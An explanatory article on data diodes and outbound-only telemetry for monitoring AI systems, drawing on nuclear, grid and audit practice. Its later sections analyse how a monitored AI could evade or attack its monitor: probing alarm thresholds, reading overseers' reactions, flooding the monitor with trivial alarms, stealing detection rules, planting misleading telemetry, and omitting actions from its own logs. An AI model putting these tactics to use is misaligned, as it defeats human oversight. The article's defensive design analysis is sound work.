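# One-way telemetry for AI oversight: how outbound-only data links protect a monitor, and what they cost

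## What a one-way telemetry link is

One-way telemetry monitors a computer system through a connection that carries data out and nothing back in. Military and intelligence agencies use one-way connections between networks with different levels of secrecy, and nuclear power plants use them to protect their control systems. Researchers now propose using them to oversee artificial intelligence. An auditor who wants continuous evidence from an AI company's servers needs a connection to them, and the company has good reason to worry about what else that connection could carry.

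### The parts and how they connect

The *monitored system* is the AI system under observation, together with the computers it runs on and any others it can reach. It might be a single coding agent (a language model that carries out tasks by running programs) on a rented server, or a whole datacenter. *Telemetry* is the stream of measurements and records about that system, such as logs of the AI's actions, copies of network traffic and readings of electrical power. A *collector*, a device at the same site, gathers the telemetry and sends it out. At the far end, a *monitor*, usually a program, examines what arrives and raises alarms. The *overseer* is the person or organisation that runs the monitor and acts on the alarms, such as the AI company's security team, an outside auditor or a government inspector.

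A compromised agent that reports its own actions can leave some out or invent others. *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents* (Akidau et al., 2026) therefore recommends that the surrounding infrastructure record the agent's interactions independently of the agent. The paper acknowledges that this protects against the agent but not against a dishonest platform operator. An AI company that wanted to deceive its auditor would also control the recording infrastructure, whatever kind of link connected it to the auditor.

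A *command* is a message that changes what its receiver does, while data is only recorded or examined. The same line of text, "delete the backup folder", is data to a program that stores it in a log and a command to a program that executes it. So a link that carries "only data" can still deliver a command if the receiving machine treats it as one. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a case in which crafted requests planted misleading telemetry, which led the AI agents that read it to compromise the computer clusters they managed.

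### One record over an ordinary connection

Suppose a coding agent installs a software package that nobody asked for. The gateway between the agent and its tools records the time, the agent's identifier, the instruction and the result. A collector batches this record with others and opens a connection to the monitor's server. Opening the connection requires traffic in both directions, because under TCP, the protocol beneath most web traffic, the two machines exchange setup messages before any data moves. The receiver then acknowledges the data it gets.

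The telemetry itself has a format that runs on top of TCP. A common one comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project. OpenTelemetry's *OTLP Specification 1.11.0* defines it as a request/response protocol, in which the collector sends a request containing the records and the server replies. The reply reports full success, partial success or failure. If no reply comes before a timer runs out, the collector should note that the data did not arrive, according to *OTLP Specification 1.10.0*, so the sending end has a record of the gap. Meanwhile the monitor compares the installed package with the agent's assigned task, finds no connection, and puts an alarm on the overseer's screen.

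A reply that confirms success needs only a few bytes, but by default OpenTelemetry lets the sending program accept a reply of up to 4 MiB for every batch, roughly four million characters of plain text. An intruder who had taken over the monitor's server could put anything in that reply. Whether this caused harm would depend on whether the collector's code for reading replies had a flaw to exploit.

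Other replies can change a collector without exploiting any flaw. OpenTelemetry's *Open Agent Management Protocol* lets an organisation manage thousands of collectors from one place. (Its "agents" are data-collecting programs, not AI agents.) Each collector reports its status to a server and receives configuration and software packages from it. The protocol's message definitions, reproduced on the code-indexing site Rust Digger, also let the server instruct a collector to perform a command such as a restart. The collector sits right beside the monitored system, and anyone who controls the server can change what the collector gathers or replace its software while the telemetry continues to flow outward.

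### The same record over a data diode

A *data diode* is hardware that physically enforces a one-way link, usually an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. The first steps for the 14:02 record are the same as before, but the collector's software requires handshake messages and acknowledgements, which cannot come back through the fibre.

The usual remedy is a proxy that stands in for the distant server. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) places this proxy on the sending side in a design for electricity networks. The proxy completes the handshake, acknowledges the data and forwards the content into the one-way link. The far side also has an ordinary server, but its replies go no further than the receiving end of the fibre. The record still reaches the monitor, and the overseer sees the same alarm.

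The acknowledgement the collector receives now means only that a proxy a few metres away has the record. Nobody at the site can learn over this link whether the overseer has it. Story and den Besten (2026), in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, point out that the receiving program cannot request a lost packet again, so the sender has to allow for losses in advance. Even looking up another machine's address on a local network requires a reply, so for their experiments they had to enter the receiver's address on the sending machine by hand.

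An overseer who reads the alarm may want more detailed logging from that agent, or may want to stop it, but cannot send either request over the diode. Doing so requires an *inbound control channel*, a deliberate route by which the overseer can query, reconfigure or stop the monitored system or the collector. Such a channel is one kind of *return path*, which is any route, intended or not, by which information from the monitor or the overseer reaches the monitored system. If a site has a diode for its telemetry but a control channel on another cable, the site as a whole is not one-way, and the diode's protection is limited by what the other cable lets through.

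### Two meanings of "outbound-only"

Network engineers use "outbound-only" for two different arrangements. In the more common one, more precisely called an *outbound-initiated connection*, a firewall lets machines inside open connections to the outside but blocks every connection that outside machines try to open. Once open, a connection carries data both ways. In web browsing, for example, the user's computer opens every connection, but most of the data flows in. The second arrangement is a *one-way link*, which can carry data in only one direction, regardless of which side opened it.

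Both appear, under separate principles, in *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in January 2026 with agencies from six other countries. The guidance is for organisations whose computers run physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. Its second principle is that all connections with the plant's network should start from inside that network. A machine that accepts connections from outside has an open port, a numbered entry point that attackers can find by scanning and then probe. If every connection starts from inside, the boundary has no such port.

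This is a real gain, but it can still leave a return path. The same guidance describes firewalls that track each connection and let replies to an authorised request through without a separate rule. It also allows equipment vendors remote access through an intermediary machine in a buffer zone, which relays their connection to the equipment. That arrangement is designed to let outside instructions reach the plant, even though the plant exposes no port of its own.

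Under the fifth principle, the agencies recommend that outbound connectivity also be unidirectional where possible. The simplest way to do this is to use a protocol that needs no replies, such as UDP, with network rules that block any return traffic. For high-threat or high-risk sites, they suggest considering hardware, including diodes, because misconfiguring a device then cannot re-enable two-way communication. Deliberate attacks are another reason to prefer hardware. A firewall is software, and Story and den Besten note that an attacker who finds a vulnerability in it could rewrite its rules. An attacker who took over the computers at both ends of a diode would still have no transmitter on the receiving side to send data back.

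An AI overseer can test a link by asking what would happen to a reply. Over an outbound-initiated connection, the reply arrives, because the protocol is designed to carry it. Under UDP with blocking rules, the firewall stops the reply as long as the rules are correct and the firewall is not compromised. A diode has no return path, so it cannot carry a reply at all. A contract or safety case could describe all three as "outbound-only", so an auditor learns very little from that phrase until someone traces the return path.

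The NCSC guidance also suggests a partial solution for an overseer who wants to query the data. Plants keep their readings in a database called a historian. The agencies advise copying it through a one-way transfer to a second historian in the buffer zone, where office computers can query the copy as often as needed. An AI overseer could search a copy of the logs in the same way. However, the copy would contain only what the collector had already sent, so someone would have to decide what to send before knowing what the questions will be.

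### From classified networks to AI audits

Government organisations developed the first data diodes in the 1980s and 1990s to move data into classified networks. Documents could enter the secret network from a less secret one, but nothing could leave. Story and den Besten tie this use to the Bell–LaPadula model, a formal account of secrecy, which implies that a compromised system's secrets stay safe if information cannot get out. Nuclear plants point the diode outward to protect integrity, the correct operation of the plant. This use corresponds to the Biba model, in which less trusted systems cannot corrupt a trusted system if it cannot receive information from them. A plant can therefore send out its readings while nothing from the office network reaches the reactor's controls, but an outward-pointing diode does not keep the plant's information secret.

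Early writing on AI containment addressed a different danger, that an AI could manipulate its overseer's judgement. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) describes role-playing experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a confined AI and talked people into releasing him, although they had a financial incentive to refuse. The paper concludes that nobody should allow an untrusted AI a two-way conversation beyond some level of intelligence, and that at a still higher level even log files and metrics require great care. A one-way link out of the AI system prevents the AI from receiving replies and adjusting its approach, but the AI can still send messages to the overseer.

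*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the proposal closest to present-day practice. It calls for independent auditors to verify the safety and security claims of leading AI companies, and it grades the confidence an audit can give on four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out materially significant deception. The upper two levels require continuous monitoring, since a company could switch off a safety feature the day after an inspection. One low-tech option is to station auditors inside the company with the same access as its employees. The paper also suggests a high-tech alternative, data diodes that continuously emit a small amount of information, negotiated in advance and perhaps formally verified, and that cannot carry malicious commands back into the server.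 An auditor might use this information to confirm that a datacenter is still running an audited model rather than training an unaudited one.

This is still a research agenda. Brundage and colleagues list open-source data diodes among their priorities for research and development, and they judge the upper two assurance levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Their suggestion also requires that no commands come in and that only a "small amount" of telemetry goes out. A diode guarantees only the first, because it enforces direction but does not limit quantity. Story and den Besten built their diode from gigabit network equipment. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which a gigabit link at full speed could send out in about four and a half hours. A company that agreed to such a link would need another component in front of the diode to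 hold the telemetry to the negotiated size and format.

Other designs from 2026 protect different things. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) uses diodes to help keep hostile states from stealing or tampering with AI models. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for parties to an AI treaty who distrust each other. Devices at the datacenter's edge send the verifying party only hashes, short fingerprints that reveal nothing useful about the traffic but later show whether anyone has altered the record of it. An optical splitter lets the datacenter's operator protect its secrets by checking every bit that leaves for the verifier. Optical isolators protect the verifier's evidence by keeping the operator from interfering with the verifier's branch of the fibre.

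That scheme as a whole is not one-way, although each optical hop in it is. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of the scheme, describes light pulses that cross from one party's electronics to the other's without any electrical contact, and a verifier that sends in audit requests thousands of times a day.

Blocking traffic in one direction can therefore protect an AI company's servers from its auditors, an auditor's evidence from the company, or a human overseer from a persuasive AI system. Anyone who designs or evaluates such a link first needs to determine which party it protects, and from whom.

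## Working out which party the link protects

A one-way link protects the sending machine from anyone at the receiving end. To take over a computer remotely or change what it does, an attacker has to get information into it, and a one-way link carries no information to the sender. An attacker at the receiving end therefore cannot use the link against the sender, regardless of the attacker's skill or any flaws in the sender's software.

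Because no data travels back over the link, nobody at the receiving end can corrupt the sender, and nobody at the sending end can read the receiver's data. The link therefore protects the sender's *integrity* and the receiver's *confidentiality*. The sender's confidentiality and the receiver's integrity need other defences, because the receiver takes in whatever the sender transmits.

Whether any of this helps the monitor depends on where the monitor sits:

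- An *outside monitor* receives telemetry at the far end of the link, on the overseer's premises.
- A *transmit-only collector* sits beside the monitored system and sends telemetry out, but accepts nothing from outside. It leaves the judging to someone else.
- A *local safety controller* also sits on site, but it watches, decides and acts by itself. It uses the link only to report its readings and what it has done.

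An outside monitor and a transmit-only collector are often the two ends of one fibre, which protects each of them from different things.

### The rules in words and symbols

The Bell–LaPadula and Biba models, together with a third rule called noninterference, make the argument precise enough to check against a real design.

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed their model in the 1970s for US military computers. Every program, file or machine x has a secrecy level C(x). A program may read only from its own level or below, and may write only to its own level or above. If x → y means that information flows from x to y, the two restrictions reduce to one:

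x → y only if C(x) ≤ C(y)

So information may flow towards greater secrecy, but not away from it.

Kenneth Biba turned the rule round in 1977 to protect integrity. Here I(x) stands for how far the assessor trusts x to be correct and uncorrupted:

x → y only if I(x) ≥ I(y)

So information may flow from a more trusted machine to a less trusted one, but not back.

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced *noninterference* in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). It uses no levels. Instead, it compares two runs of the same system. In one run everybody acts as they like, and in the other the analyst deletes every action by some group G. If another user v sees exactly the same thing in both runs, whatever the actions were, then G does not interfere with v. With w for the sequence of actions, w∖G for that sequence without G's actions, and out_v for what v sees:

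out_v(w) = out_v(w∖G) for every w

This test catches effects that a list of permitted messages would miss. Suppose a collector sends a batch of records over an ordinary connection and the overseer's server confirms receipt. If the analyst deletes the server's reply, the collector times out and logs a failure. The reply changes what the collector does, so the overseer's side interferes with the site, even though the reply contains no command.

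If the batch crosses a diode and a proxy at the site confirms it, the collector sees the same confirmation whether the overseer's server is working, broken or under an attacker's control, so the overseer's side no longer interferes. However, the equation covers only the routes in the analyst's model. An overseer can still interfere with the site by telephoning to ask for a change, because the call does not pass through the diode.

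The levels in the other two rules depend on who assigns them. An AI company trusts its own servers more than an auditor's, so by the company's labels telemetry flows from a more trusted machine to a less trusted one, which Biba's rule allows. The auditor trusts the monitor more than the AI system it watches, so by the auditor's labels the same telemetry breaks the rule.

| Placement | Bell–LaPadula (secrecy) | Biba (integrity) | Noninterference |
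|---|---|---|---|
| Outside monitor | Holds for the overseer's rules and verdicts. Fails for the company's secrets unless a trusted filter clears the telemetry first. | Holds by the company's labels. Fails by the overseer's, because the monitor reads from a system it does not trust. | The overseer's side cannot affect the monitored system. The monitored system does affect the monitor. |
| Transmit-only collector | Fails for any secrets the collector holds, unless a trusted filter clears what it sends. | Holds on the outbound link. Fails at the tap if the collector is meant to be more trustworthy than the monitored system. | Outsiders cannot affect the collector. The monitored system can, to a degree that depends on the tap. |
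| Local safety controller | Fails for any secret settings that its reports reveal. | Holds on the reporting link, and for the controller as a whole if it has trusted sensors of its own. | The plant network cannot affect the controller. The physical process affects it through the sensors. |

### An outside monitor has to read what it does not trust

The overseer assigns the monitor a higher integrity level than the monitored system, but every record flows from the system to the monitor. This conflicts with Biba's rule, which forbids reading data from a lower integrity level. Better hardware cannot remove the conflict, because a monitor that followed the rule could not read anything from the system it was watching.

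Biba also described a less strict policy, under which a program may read anything but then drops to the integrity level of the least trusted thing it has read. Under this policy, the monitor would count as no more trustworthy than the AI system after reading its first telemetry record. That rating is fair for a program that acts on whatever it reads. To earn a higher one, the monitor must accept no commands from the telemetry and check every record before using it. Both protections have to be designed into the monitor, because a diode provides neither.

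The diode keeps the monitor's rules and verdicts from travelling back to the AI system. Because the system gets no reply when a record is rejected, it cannot keep trying variations until one is accepted.

The usual terms for connecting classified networks can obscure this split. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) calls the more trusted of two networks the *high side* and the less trusted the *low side*. The high side is typically also the more secret, but the guidance notes that this may not hold where integrity matters most, as in critical infrastructure. It also may not hold in AI oversight, where the AI company's servers may hold the more valuable secrets, such as the model's weights, while the monitor has to be the more trustworthy machine. Someone who labels one end "high" without specifying whether that means more secret or more trusted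 could easily point the diode the wrong way.

The guidance lists central audit and monitoring systems that gather input from several networks among its uses, and describes attacks on such connections. An attacker on the low side may send up malicious content to damage or disable the high side, or malicious software that then leaks the high side's data back down. If the monitor is the high side, a diode pointing towards it stops the leak over that link, but the malicious content still arrives. The Australian Cyber Security Centre therefore warns against relying on a diode with no further security enforcement. It also lists audit and monitoring systems among the peripheral targets that an attacker might compromise to undermine the connection they support.

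In its government security manual, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, gives a further reason for using diodes. A diode forces incoming and outgoing data onto separate paths, which makes it hard for an attacker to use the same path to launch an attack and extract the results. An AI system that corrupted an outside monitor would need a second route to find out whether it had succeeded, so an attack would be harder to develop by trial and error. Separating the paths does not help against an attack that works the first time or one that the attacker has rehearsed on a copy of the monitor.

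If the server holds company secrets that the auditor may not see, its telemetry flows from a higher secrecy level to a lower one, which Bell and LaPadula's rule forbids. Their model makes an exception for *trusted subjects*, programs that may write to a lower level because someone has established that they release only what they should. A filter in front of the diode would be a trusted subject. The auditor therefore relies on the diode and the company on the filter, and each should inspect the component it relies on.

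### A collector that only transmits

Nobody outside can restart, reconfigure or replace the software on a transmit-only collector over its link. So an attacker who takes over the overseer's network can't use the link to gain control of the collector, which sits next to the monitored system.

Electricity companies value this arrangement because many of their older control devices cannot check who sent a command. As *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* explains, such a device will obey a forged command to open a circuit breaker. The newer equipment around it is often more exposed. For example, a household can reach its smart meter from a home computer, and anyone can walk up to a public car charger. With a diode at the boundary of the older network, a compromised meter or charger can receive data from that network but cannot send a false command into it. If analysis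 outside the network suggests a change inside it, a person has to relay the suggestion.

The same paper questions proposals to add a reverse channel to a diode, because it is highly uncertain whether the modified device would keep its advantages over a firewall. For networks that need two-way exchange, the paper recommends assuming that some devices inside are already compromised and detecting the false commands they send. Its design places a "protection agent" on the local network that listens to every command and compares it with an authenticated copy from the control centre. Because this on-site monitor has an incoming channel, the direction of the link no longer protects it, and its security depends on how well the operator has hardened it.

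The diode faces outward, so it doesn't protect the side where the collector connects to the monitored system. That side can be exposed. In the older grid networks the paper describes, many devices share a single cable, and a compromised device can pose as the control centre and send orders to the rest. Every device on the cable could send messages to a collector that joined as an ordinary participant. A tap that only copies traffic keeps the collector out of the exchange, but the collector's software must still interpret the bytes, and a crafted message could exploit a flaw in that software. A simple power meter gives an attacker fewer ways to do this, because the collector receives only a series of numbers.

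If the monitored system does corrupt the collector, the one-way link makes recovery harder. The collector keeps sending false telemetry, and the overseer cannot send back a repair or even a test question, so someone has to visit the site. This is a serious drawback for an overseer who worries mainly about the AI system rather than outside attackers, and for that overseer the choice of tap deserves more attention than the choice of diode.

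The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has addressed the opposite risk, that monitoring could endanger the monitored plant. Under the NRC's *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), a draft guide issued for comment in June, operators may use diodes to keep a secure zone's network from extending past its physical boundary. The draft also covers cybersecurity operations centres, which monitor a plant's systems in real time and may respond automatically. An operator may need to analyse whether the centre's interactions with those systems create a new way to attack them. Automatic response usually requires a route into the plant, so a centre that can respond automatically will rarely be connected by a purely one-way link.

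### A controller that acts by itself

When the monitor is a local safety controller, it is at the sending end of the link, so outbound-only reporting protects it from the system it watches. A reactor protection system, for example, reads sensors for pressure, temperature and other quantities, and shuts the reactor down if the readings pass fixed limits. Operators need to know what it is doing, so it reports to the rest of the plant. If the reporting link is one-way, nobody on the plant network can use it to send the controller a command.

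The plant still influences the controller through the sensors, so strict noninterference fails. This influence is necessary, because a controller that didn't respond to rising pressure would be useless. The designer wants the plant to affect the controller only through the sensor measurements. An attacker who has taken over the plant's ordinary controls can raise the pressure, but the controller then shuts the reactor down. To prevent the shutdown, the attacker would have to falsify the sensor readings, so the controller needs sensors that the ordinary controls cannot alter.

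A controller that takes no commands must have its whole decision rule stored on site in advance. This works for a pressure limit, because the controller only has to compare two numbers. Judging whether a coding agent had a good reason to install a software package is much harder, and depends on a task that changes from day to day. A local controller for an AI system would be better suited to enforcing simple physical limits, such as a maximum power draw or volume of outgoing data. It could not by itself recognise most of the misbehaviour that an outside monitor looks for.

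### What US nuclear regulators ask for

Nuclear plants have two boundaries where a one-way link could go, one between the plant and the outside world and one between the safety system and the rest of the plant. US practice differs between the two.

At the inner boundary, the NRC has accepted two-way communication under strict conditions. *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms—Communications Issues (HICRc)* (2009) gives the NRC staff's position. Plants divide their safety equipment into independent *divisions*, so that a failure in one does not disable the others. A safety channel should not depend on anything outside its own division to perform its safety function, and no outside signal may block or delay that function. The channel should receive no outside communication unless it supports or enhances the safety function. One recognised exception is the logic by which several divisions vote on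 whether to act, which needs input from each of them.

Even useful messages can be worth refusing because handling them adds complexity. For example, comparing sensor readings across divisions can reveal a faulty sensor, but the code to do this adds opportunities for error and could let one division influence another. The NRC therefore wants such comparisons to run outside the safety system.

Where data do come in, a separate communications processor handles them and leaves them in memory that it shares with the safety processor. The safety processor does not perform handshakes or accept interrupts from outside its division. It uses only predefined sets of data stored at fixed places in memory, and no incoming message may make it run a different part of its program. These conditions guard against communication faults that the staff lists as plausible, including messages that arrive twice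 or out of order, messages from unknown sources, and messages too long for the memory reserved for them, which can overwrite adjacent memory.

In Biba's terms, these conditions let the safety processor read from less trusted equipment while limiting how the data can affect it. An outside monitor for an AI system needs the same protection, but this is harder to provide because reducing the monitor's input to a few fixed fields would discard much of what it is meant to observe.

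Engineers also sometimes have to change a safety controller's settings. The 2009 guidance requires that the workstation they use be physically unable to change more than one division at once. Either someone unplugs a cable, or a keylock switch breaks the circuit or blocks the signal through hardwired logic. The NRC rejects disconnection by software.

In March 2021 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC, argued that this was not enough. It wanted the Commission's design reviews to insist on one-way hardware wherever a system of high safety significance communicates with one of lower significance. *Concerns Pertaining to Uni-Directional Communications (Not Implemented in Software)* (Sampson, 2021) reported the response of a team of NRC experts. The team found that every operating US power reactor had already committed to one-way hardware between its protected networks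 and any external network. It declined to recommend a mandate because it thought one would not increase protection and would reduce flexibility, particularly for future reactors that might run remotely or autonomously.

The team's evidence is stronger for the outer boundary than for the inner one. One-way hardware around the whole plant keeps out an attacker from the internet, but it does not separate the safety system from an attacker already inside, perhaps through an infected laptop. The team's point about remote operation is harder to dismiss, since a reactor that takes instructions from a distant control room cannot have a purely one-way boundary. The same is true of any AI system that an overseer expects to stop from a distance.

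The committee got part of what it wanted when the staff agreed to name one-way hardware as an acceptable approach in designing safety systems, according to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Draft Regulatory Guide 1.152, Revision 4* (2022). The NRC incorporated its 2009 guidance into that revision in July 2023.

The NRC also revised its security guidance. In a 2022 draft of Regulatory Guide 5.71, it described an acceptable network with safety systems at Level 4, the most protected level. Data flow only one way, from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2, and the NRC preferred to enforce this with hardware. However, Level 4 also contains security systems and other equipment important to safety, and systems within a level may communicate with each other. The one-way boundary around Level 4 can therefore leave a two-way path between a safety controller and other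 systems at that level.

Gavrilas (2023), in *Response to SRM-CTH210414-NSIR, Issuance of Regulatory Guide 5.71, Revision 1*, told the commissioners that the staff had published the finished guide that February, partly to address the review of the committee's letter. The guide is not binding, but the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026) names it as one of two documents on which reactor operators typically base the cybersecurity plans that a 2009 regulation requires. The NRC is revising the guide again and includes the draft in its *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026).

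### What a transmit-only connection would have changed in the TRITON attack

In 2017 intruders reached a refinery's safety controllers over its network and tried to reprogram them. In an indictment unsealed in March 2022, the US Department of Justice accused an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute of carrying out the attack with others. Prosecutors say the attackers installed malware, now known as TRITON, on safety equipment made by Schneider Electric, and designed it to let the refinery run unsafely while the safety system appeared normal. Instead the malware caused a fault, and the safety system shut the refinery down twice.

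FireEye, the security company whose Mandiant unit investigated, described the route in *Attackers Deploy New ICS Attack Framework "TRITON"* (2017). The intruders gained remote access to an engineering workstation, a Windows computer that could program the safety controllers. From there, the malware used the controllers' own programming protocol to read and write their programs. The malware had the same name as a legitimate application for reviewing the controllers' logs. An engineer or an intruder could therefore read the safety system's records and rewrite its logic from the same machine. The attack came to light because the controllers' redundant processors found a mismatch in their code, which triggered a safe shutdown.

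Suppose instead that the safety controllers had only been able to send data to the plant network. The intruders could still have taken over a workstation there, read the safety system's reports, shown the operators false readings, or interfered with the refinery's ordinary controls. But they could not have opened a programming session with the safety controllers or sent them a new program. If the process had become dangerous, the intact controllers would still have shut it down. FireEye recommended a one-way gateway, rather than a two-way connection, for any application that needs data from a safety system.

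A diode placed only at the refinery's outer boundary would have given less protection, because it would have blocked intruders who came in over the internet but not those who had reached the plant network another way.

With a diode on the reporting link, engineers would still have needed a way to program the controllers. FireEye advised keeping programming workstations off every other network and turning the controllers' physical key to the programming position only for scheduled work. Schneider Electric reported that the refinery's key had been in that position during the attack. The key was also weaker than the switch the NRC requires. The US government's analysis of the malware, which it called HatMan, found that once installed, it let an attacker alter the controller's memory whatever the key's position. A switch that physically broke the programming circuit would have cut the attacker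 off even after the malware was installed.

With the reporting link one-way and the programming circuit disconnected, an attacker would have had to corrupt the laptop or the update that engineers carried to the controller, or get into the building. The NRC's 2022 draft lists supply chains, portable media, wireless connections and physical presence as ways to bypass a diode, so it does not accept a diode alone as adequate protection.

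## Checking which attacks the missing return path stops

A one-way link would have protected the refinery's safety controllers because nothing could reach them through it. An outside monitor is at the receiving end of the link, so the missing return path protects it less. An attacker can still send data to the monitor but receives nothing back.

The attacker is either the monitored AI system or an intruder who controls it, and can influence what the collector sends. To judge whether the missing return path stops an attack, an assessor can list what the attack requires, cross out anything that would have to come back from the monitor, and check whether the attack could still succeed with what remains. The monitor's other connections also matter, because a reply that cannot cross the diode may leave through one of them.

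| Attack on the monitor | What the attacker needs | Needs a reply? | Effect of the missing return path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote login | A session in which the monitor answers | Yes | Stopped over the link |
| Management command in one message | Software that obeys commands from the link | No | Untouched |
| Intrusion in several steps | Information from the monitor along the way | Yes | Stopped, or reduced to guesswork |
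| Making the monitor call out | A flaw that makes the monitor fetch something from elsewhere | Yes, over a connection the monitor opens | Stopped only if the monitor has no other route out |
| Probing for alarm thresholds | A sign of whether each attempt raised an alarm | Yes, though the overseer's reaction can serve as one | Hindered |
| Theft of detection rules | A way to carry the rules out, or a copy kept elsewhere | Yes, unless there is another copy | Stopped over the link only |
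| Single malicious packet | A flaw in the code that reads incoming data | No | Untouched, although the attacker cannot see the result |
| Flooding | Control over enough telemetry to overwhelm the monitor | No | Untouched, and the monitor cannot ask the sender to slow down |

### Logging in and intruding step by step

Logging in to a computer remotely requires messages in both directions. The two machines agree on how to encrypt the session, the user proves their identity, and the computer responds to each instruction. An attacker cannot get past the first exchange over a one-way link, even with a stolen password. But the monitor's administrators still log in from somewhere, usually the overseer's own network, and an attacker who can get into that network can use the password there.

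Some management commands fit in a single message and take effect without a reply. A diode lets these through, so the monitor's software has to reject them.

Many intrusions take several steps, each of which depends on what the last one revealed. For example, operating systems load programs at unpredictable places in memory, so an intruder may need the target to disclose a location before going further. Without a reply, the intruder has to guess. If there are 65,536 equally likely positions, a single guess will almost certainly be wrong, and a wrong guess will often crash the program. If the program restarts at a new random position each time, about 45,000 attempts give an even chance of success. A monitor that restarts after every crash without alerting anyone allows those attempts, so repeated crashes should prompt a person to investigate.

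The proxy on the sending side of the diode replies to the attacker because it completes handshakes on behalf of the distant server. This exposes the proxy to a full two-way intrusion, and an attacker who takes it over can send any data over the fibre. The monitor therefore cannot rely on the proxy to discard malformed records and has to check them again itself.

### Making the monitor call out

An attacker who cannot open a connection to a machine may be able to make the machine open one. Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021, allowed this kind of attack through ordinary logging. It was in Log4j, a free library that many Java programs use to write logs. According to the security notice from the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the library, an attacker who controlled the text of a log message could make Log4j load code from an outside server and run it. Apache gave the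 flaw the maximum severity score of 10. The attacker needed no account on the target or direct connection to it. The text could enter through a public web form and later reach a vulnerable program on an internal machine that only collected logs.

A telemetry monitor is an obvious target for such text because it records what other machines send. For the attack to work, the text has to arrive, the library has to send its request, the attacker's server has to answer, and the program has to run the answer. A diode doesn't stop the text from arriving, but if the monitor has no route out, the request can't reach the attacker's server and the attack fails.

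However, the request would leave through whatever other connection the monitor has, not through the diode. If the monitor can also reach the internet through an office network, the diode does not stop the attack. A monitor that emails its alarms to the overseer has such a connection. An assessor therefore needs to trace every route out of the monitor, including the service that looks up internet addresses, because an attacker can learn from a lookup alone that the text has reached a vulnerable program.

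Later that month Apache fixed a related flaw that isolation would not have protected against. In some configurations, crafted text made the library call the same procedure repeatedly until the program crashed, without needing an outgoing request. An attacker could have disabled an isolated monitor this way, but not taken control of it.

### Finding out where the alarms are set

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when an AI system sends out more than a certain amount of data in a day, and the AI knows only that the limit is between 0 and 1,000 gigabytes. If it could see the alarm, it could try 500, then 250 or 750, and halve the range each time. It would find the limit to within a gigabyte in ten attempts, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

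An AI that sees nothing has to choose an amount blindly. If every limit in the range is equally likely, the chance of sending x gigabytes without an alarm is 1 − x/1,000, and the average amount it gets away with in one attempt is:

x × (1 − x/1,000)

The average amount the AI sends undetected is largest at x = 500, where it is 250 gigabytes and the AI sets off the alarm half the time. An AI that knew the limit could send right up to it and average 500 gigabytes without setting off the alarm. In this simple case, withholding the result halves the AI's average gain and adds a large risk of discovery.

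The overseer's behaviour can still reveal the result. If every alarm leads to a shutdown within the hour, an AI that is still running after two hours knows that its last attempt was below the limit and can gradually increase the amount. If several copies share what they learn, the others can keep probing after one is shut down. So a diode hinders probing but cannot stop it unless the overseer's reactions are also hard to read.

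An attacker could avoid this work by stealing the rules. A diode keeps the monitor's copy from coming back over the link, but organisations usually keep other copies in code repositories and backups. If the monitor is a commercial product, the attacker may be able to buy one and experiment on it. A coding agent that helped to write the rules may already know them.

### Attacks that work on arrival

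The Witty worm of March 2004 spread through firewalls and network monitors made by Internet Security Systems, a US company. It exploited a flaw in the code these products used to interpret messages from a chat program. The protected computer did not have to be running that program, because the security software examined the traffic anyway. One packet was enough to take over the machine, even if no reply was sent back.

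Colleen Shannon and David Moore of CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, reconstructed the outbreak in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*. They found that the worm began spreading one day after the flaw became public and infected about 12,000 machines, most of the vulnerable ones, within 45 minutes. Each infected machine repeatedly sent copies of the worm to random addresses and then overwrote part of its own disk, until the machine failed.

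If a vulnerable monitor had been receiving copied network traffic through a diode, the packet could still have infected it and destroyed its data. The worm could not have spread from there if the monitor had no other connection. Sending summaries instead of copied traffic would have kept the packet away from the monitor, but the collector that wrote the summaries would have had to interpret the packet instead. An attack that uses text a language-model monitor mistakes for an instruction also works without a reply.

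An AI system can flood a monitor without exploiting a flaw, by generating more activity than the monitor can examine. Over an ordinary connection, a receiver that falls behind can send back a limit on how much more data it will accept. A monitor behind a diode can't, and a gigabit link at full speed delivers 10.8 terabytes a day. If 100,000 records arrive each second and the monitor can examine only 10,000, it must either fall further behind or discard most of them. If it discards records at random, each incriminating record has a 90% chance of going unexamined.

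The rate limit belongs on the sending side, in a component that the AI system cannot alter. The monitor can also treat a sudden rise in volume as suspicious in itself. Neither measure helps much if the AI floods the overseer with genuine but trivial alarms, because these use very little bandwidth.

### A proof about receivers that never transmit

*Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that a receiver that never transmits leaves a remote attacker no network-reachable channel. The design is a computer that runs a small AI model locally in places such as clinics and banks. It receives data by satellite broadcast or through a diode, and shows its results on a screen as codes for a phone to scan. Like an outside monitor, it sits at the receiving end of a one-way link.

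They define a remote compromise as one that uses a channel c with three properties. The attacker can write to it, W(c). The computer reads what the attacker wrote, R(c). And the attacker can reach it without being physically present or operating a radio transmitter, N(c). With S for the set of all the computer's interfaces, the claim is that no channel has all three:

{c in S : W(c) and R(c) and N(c)} = ∅

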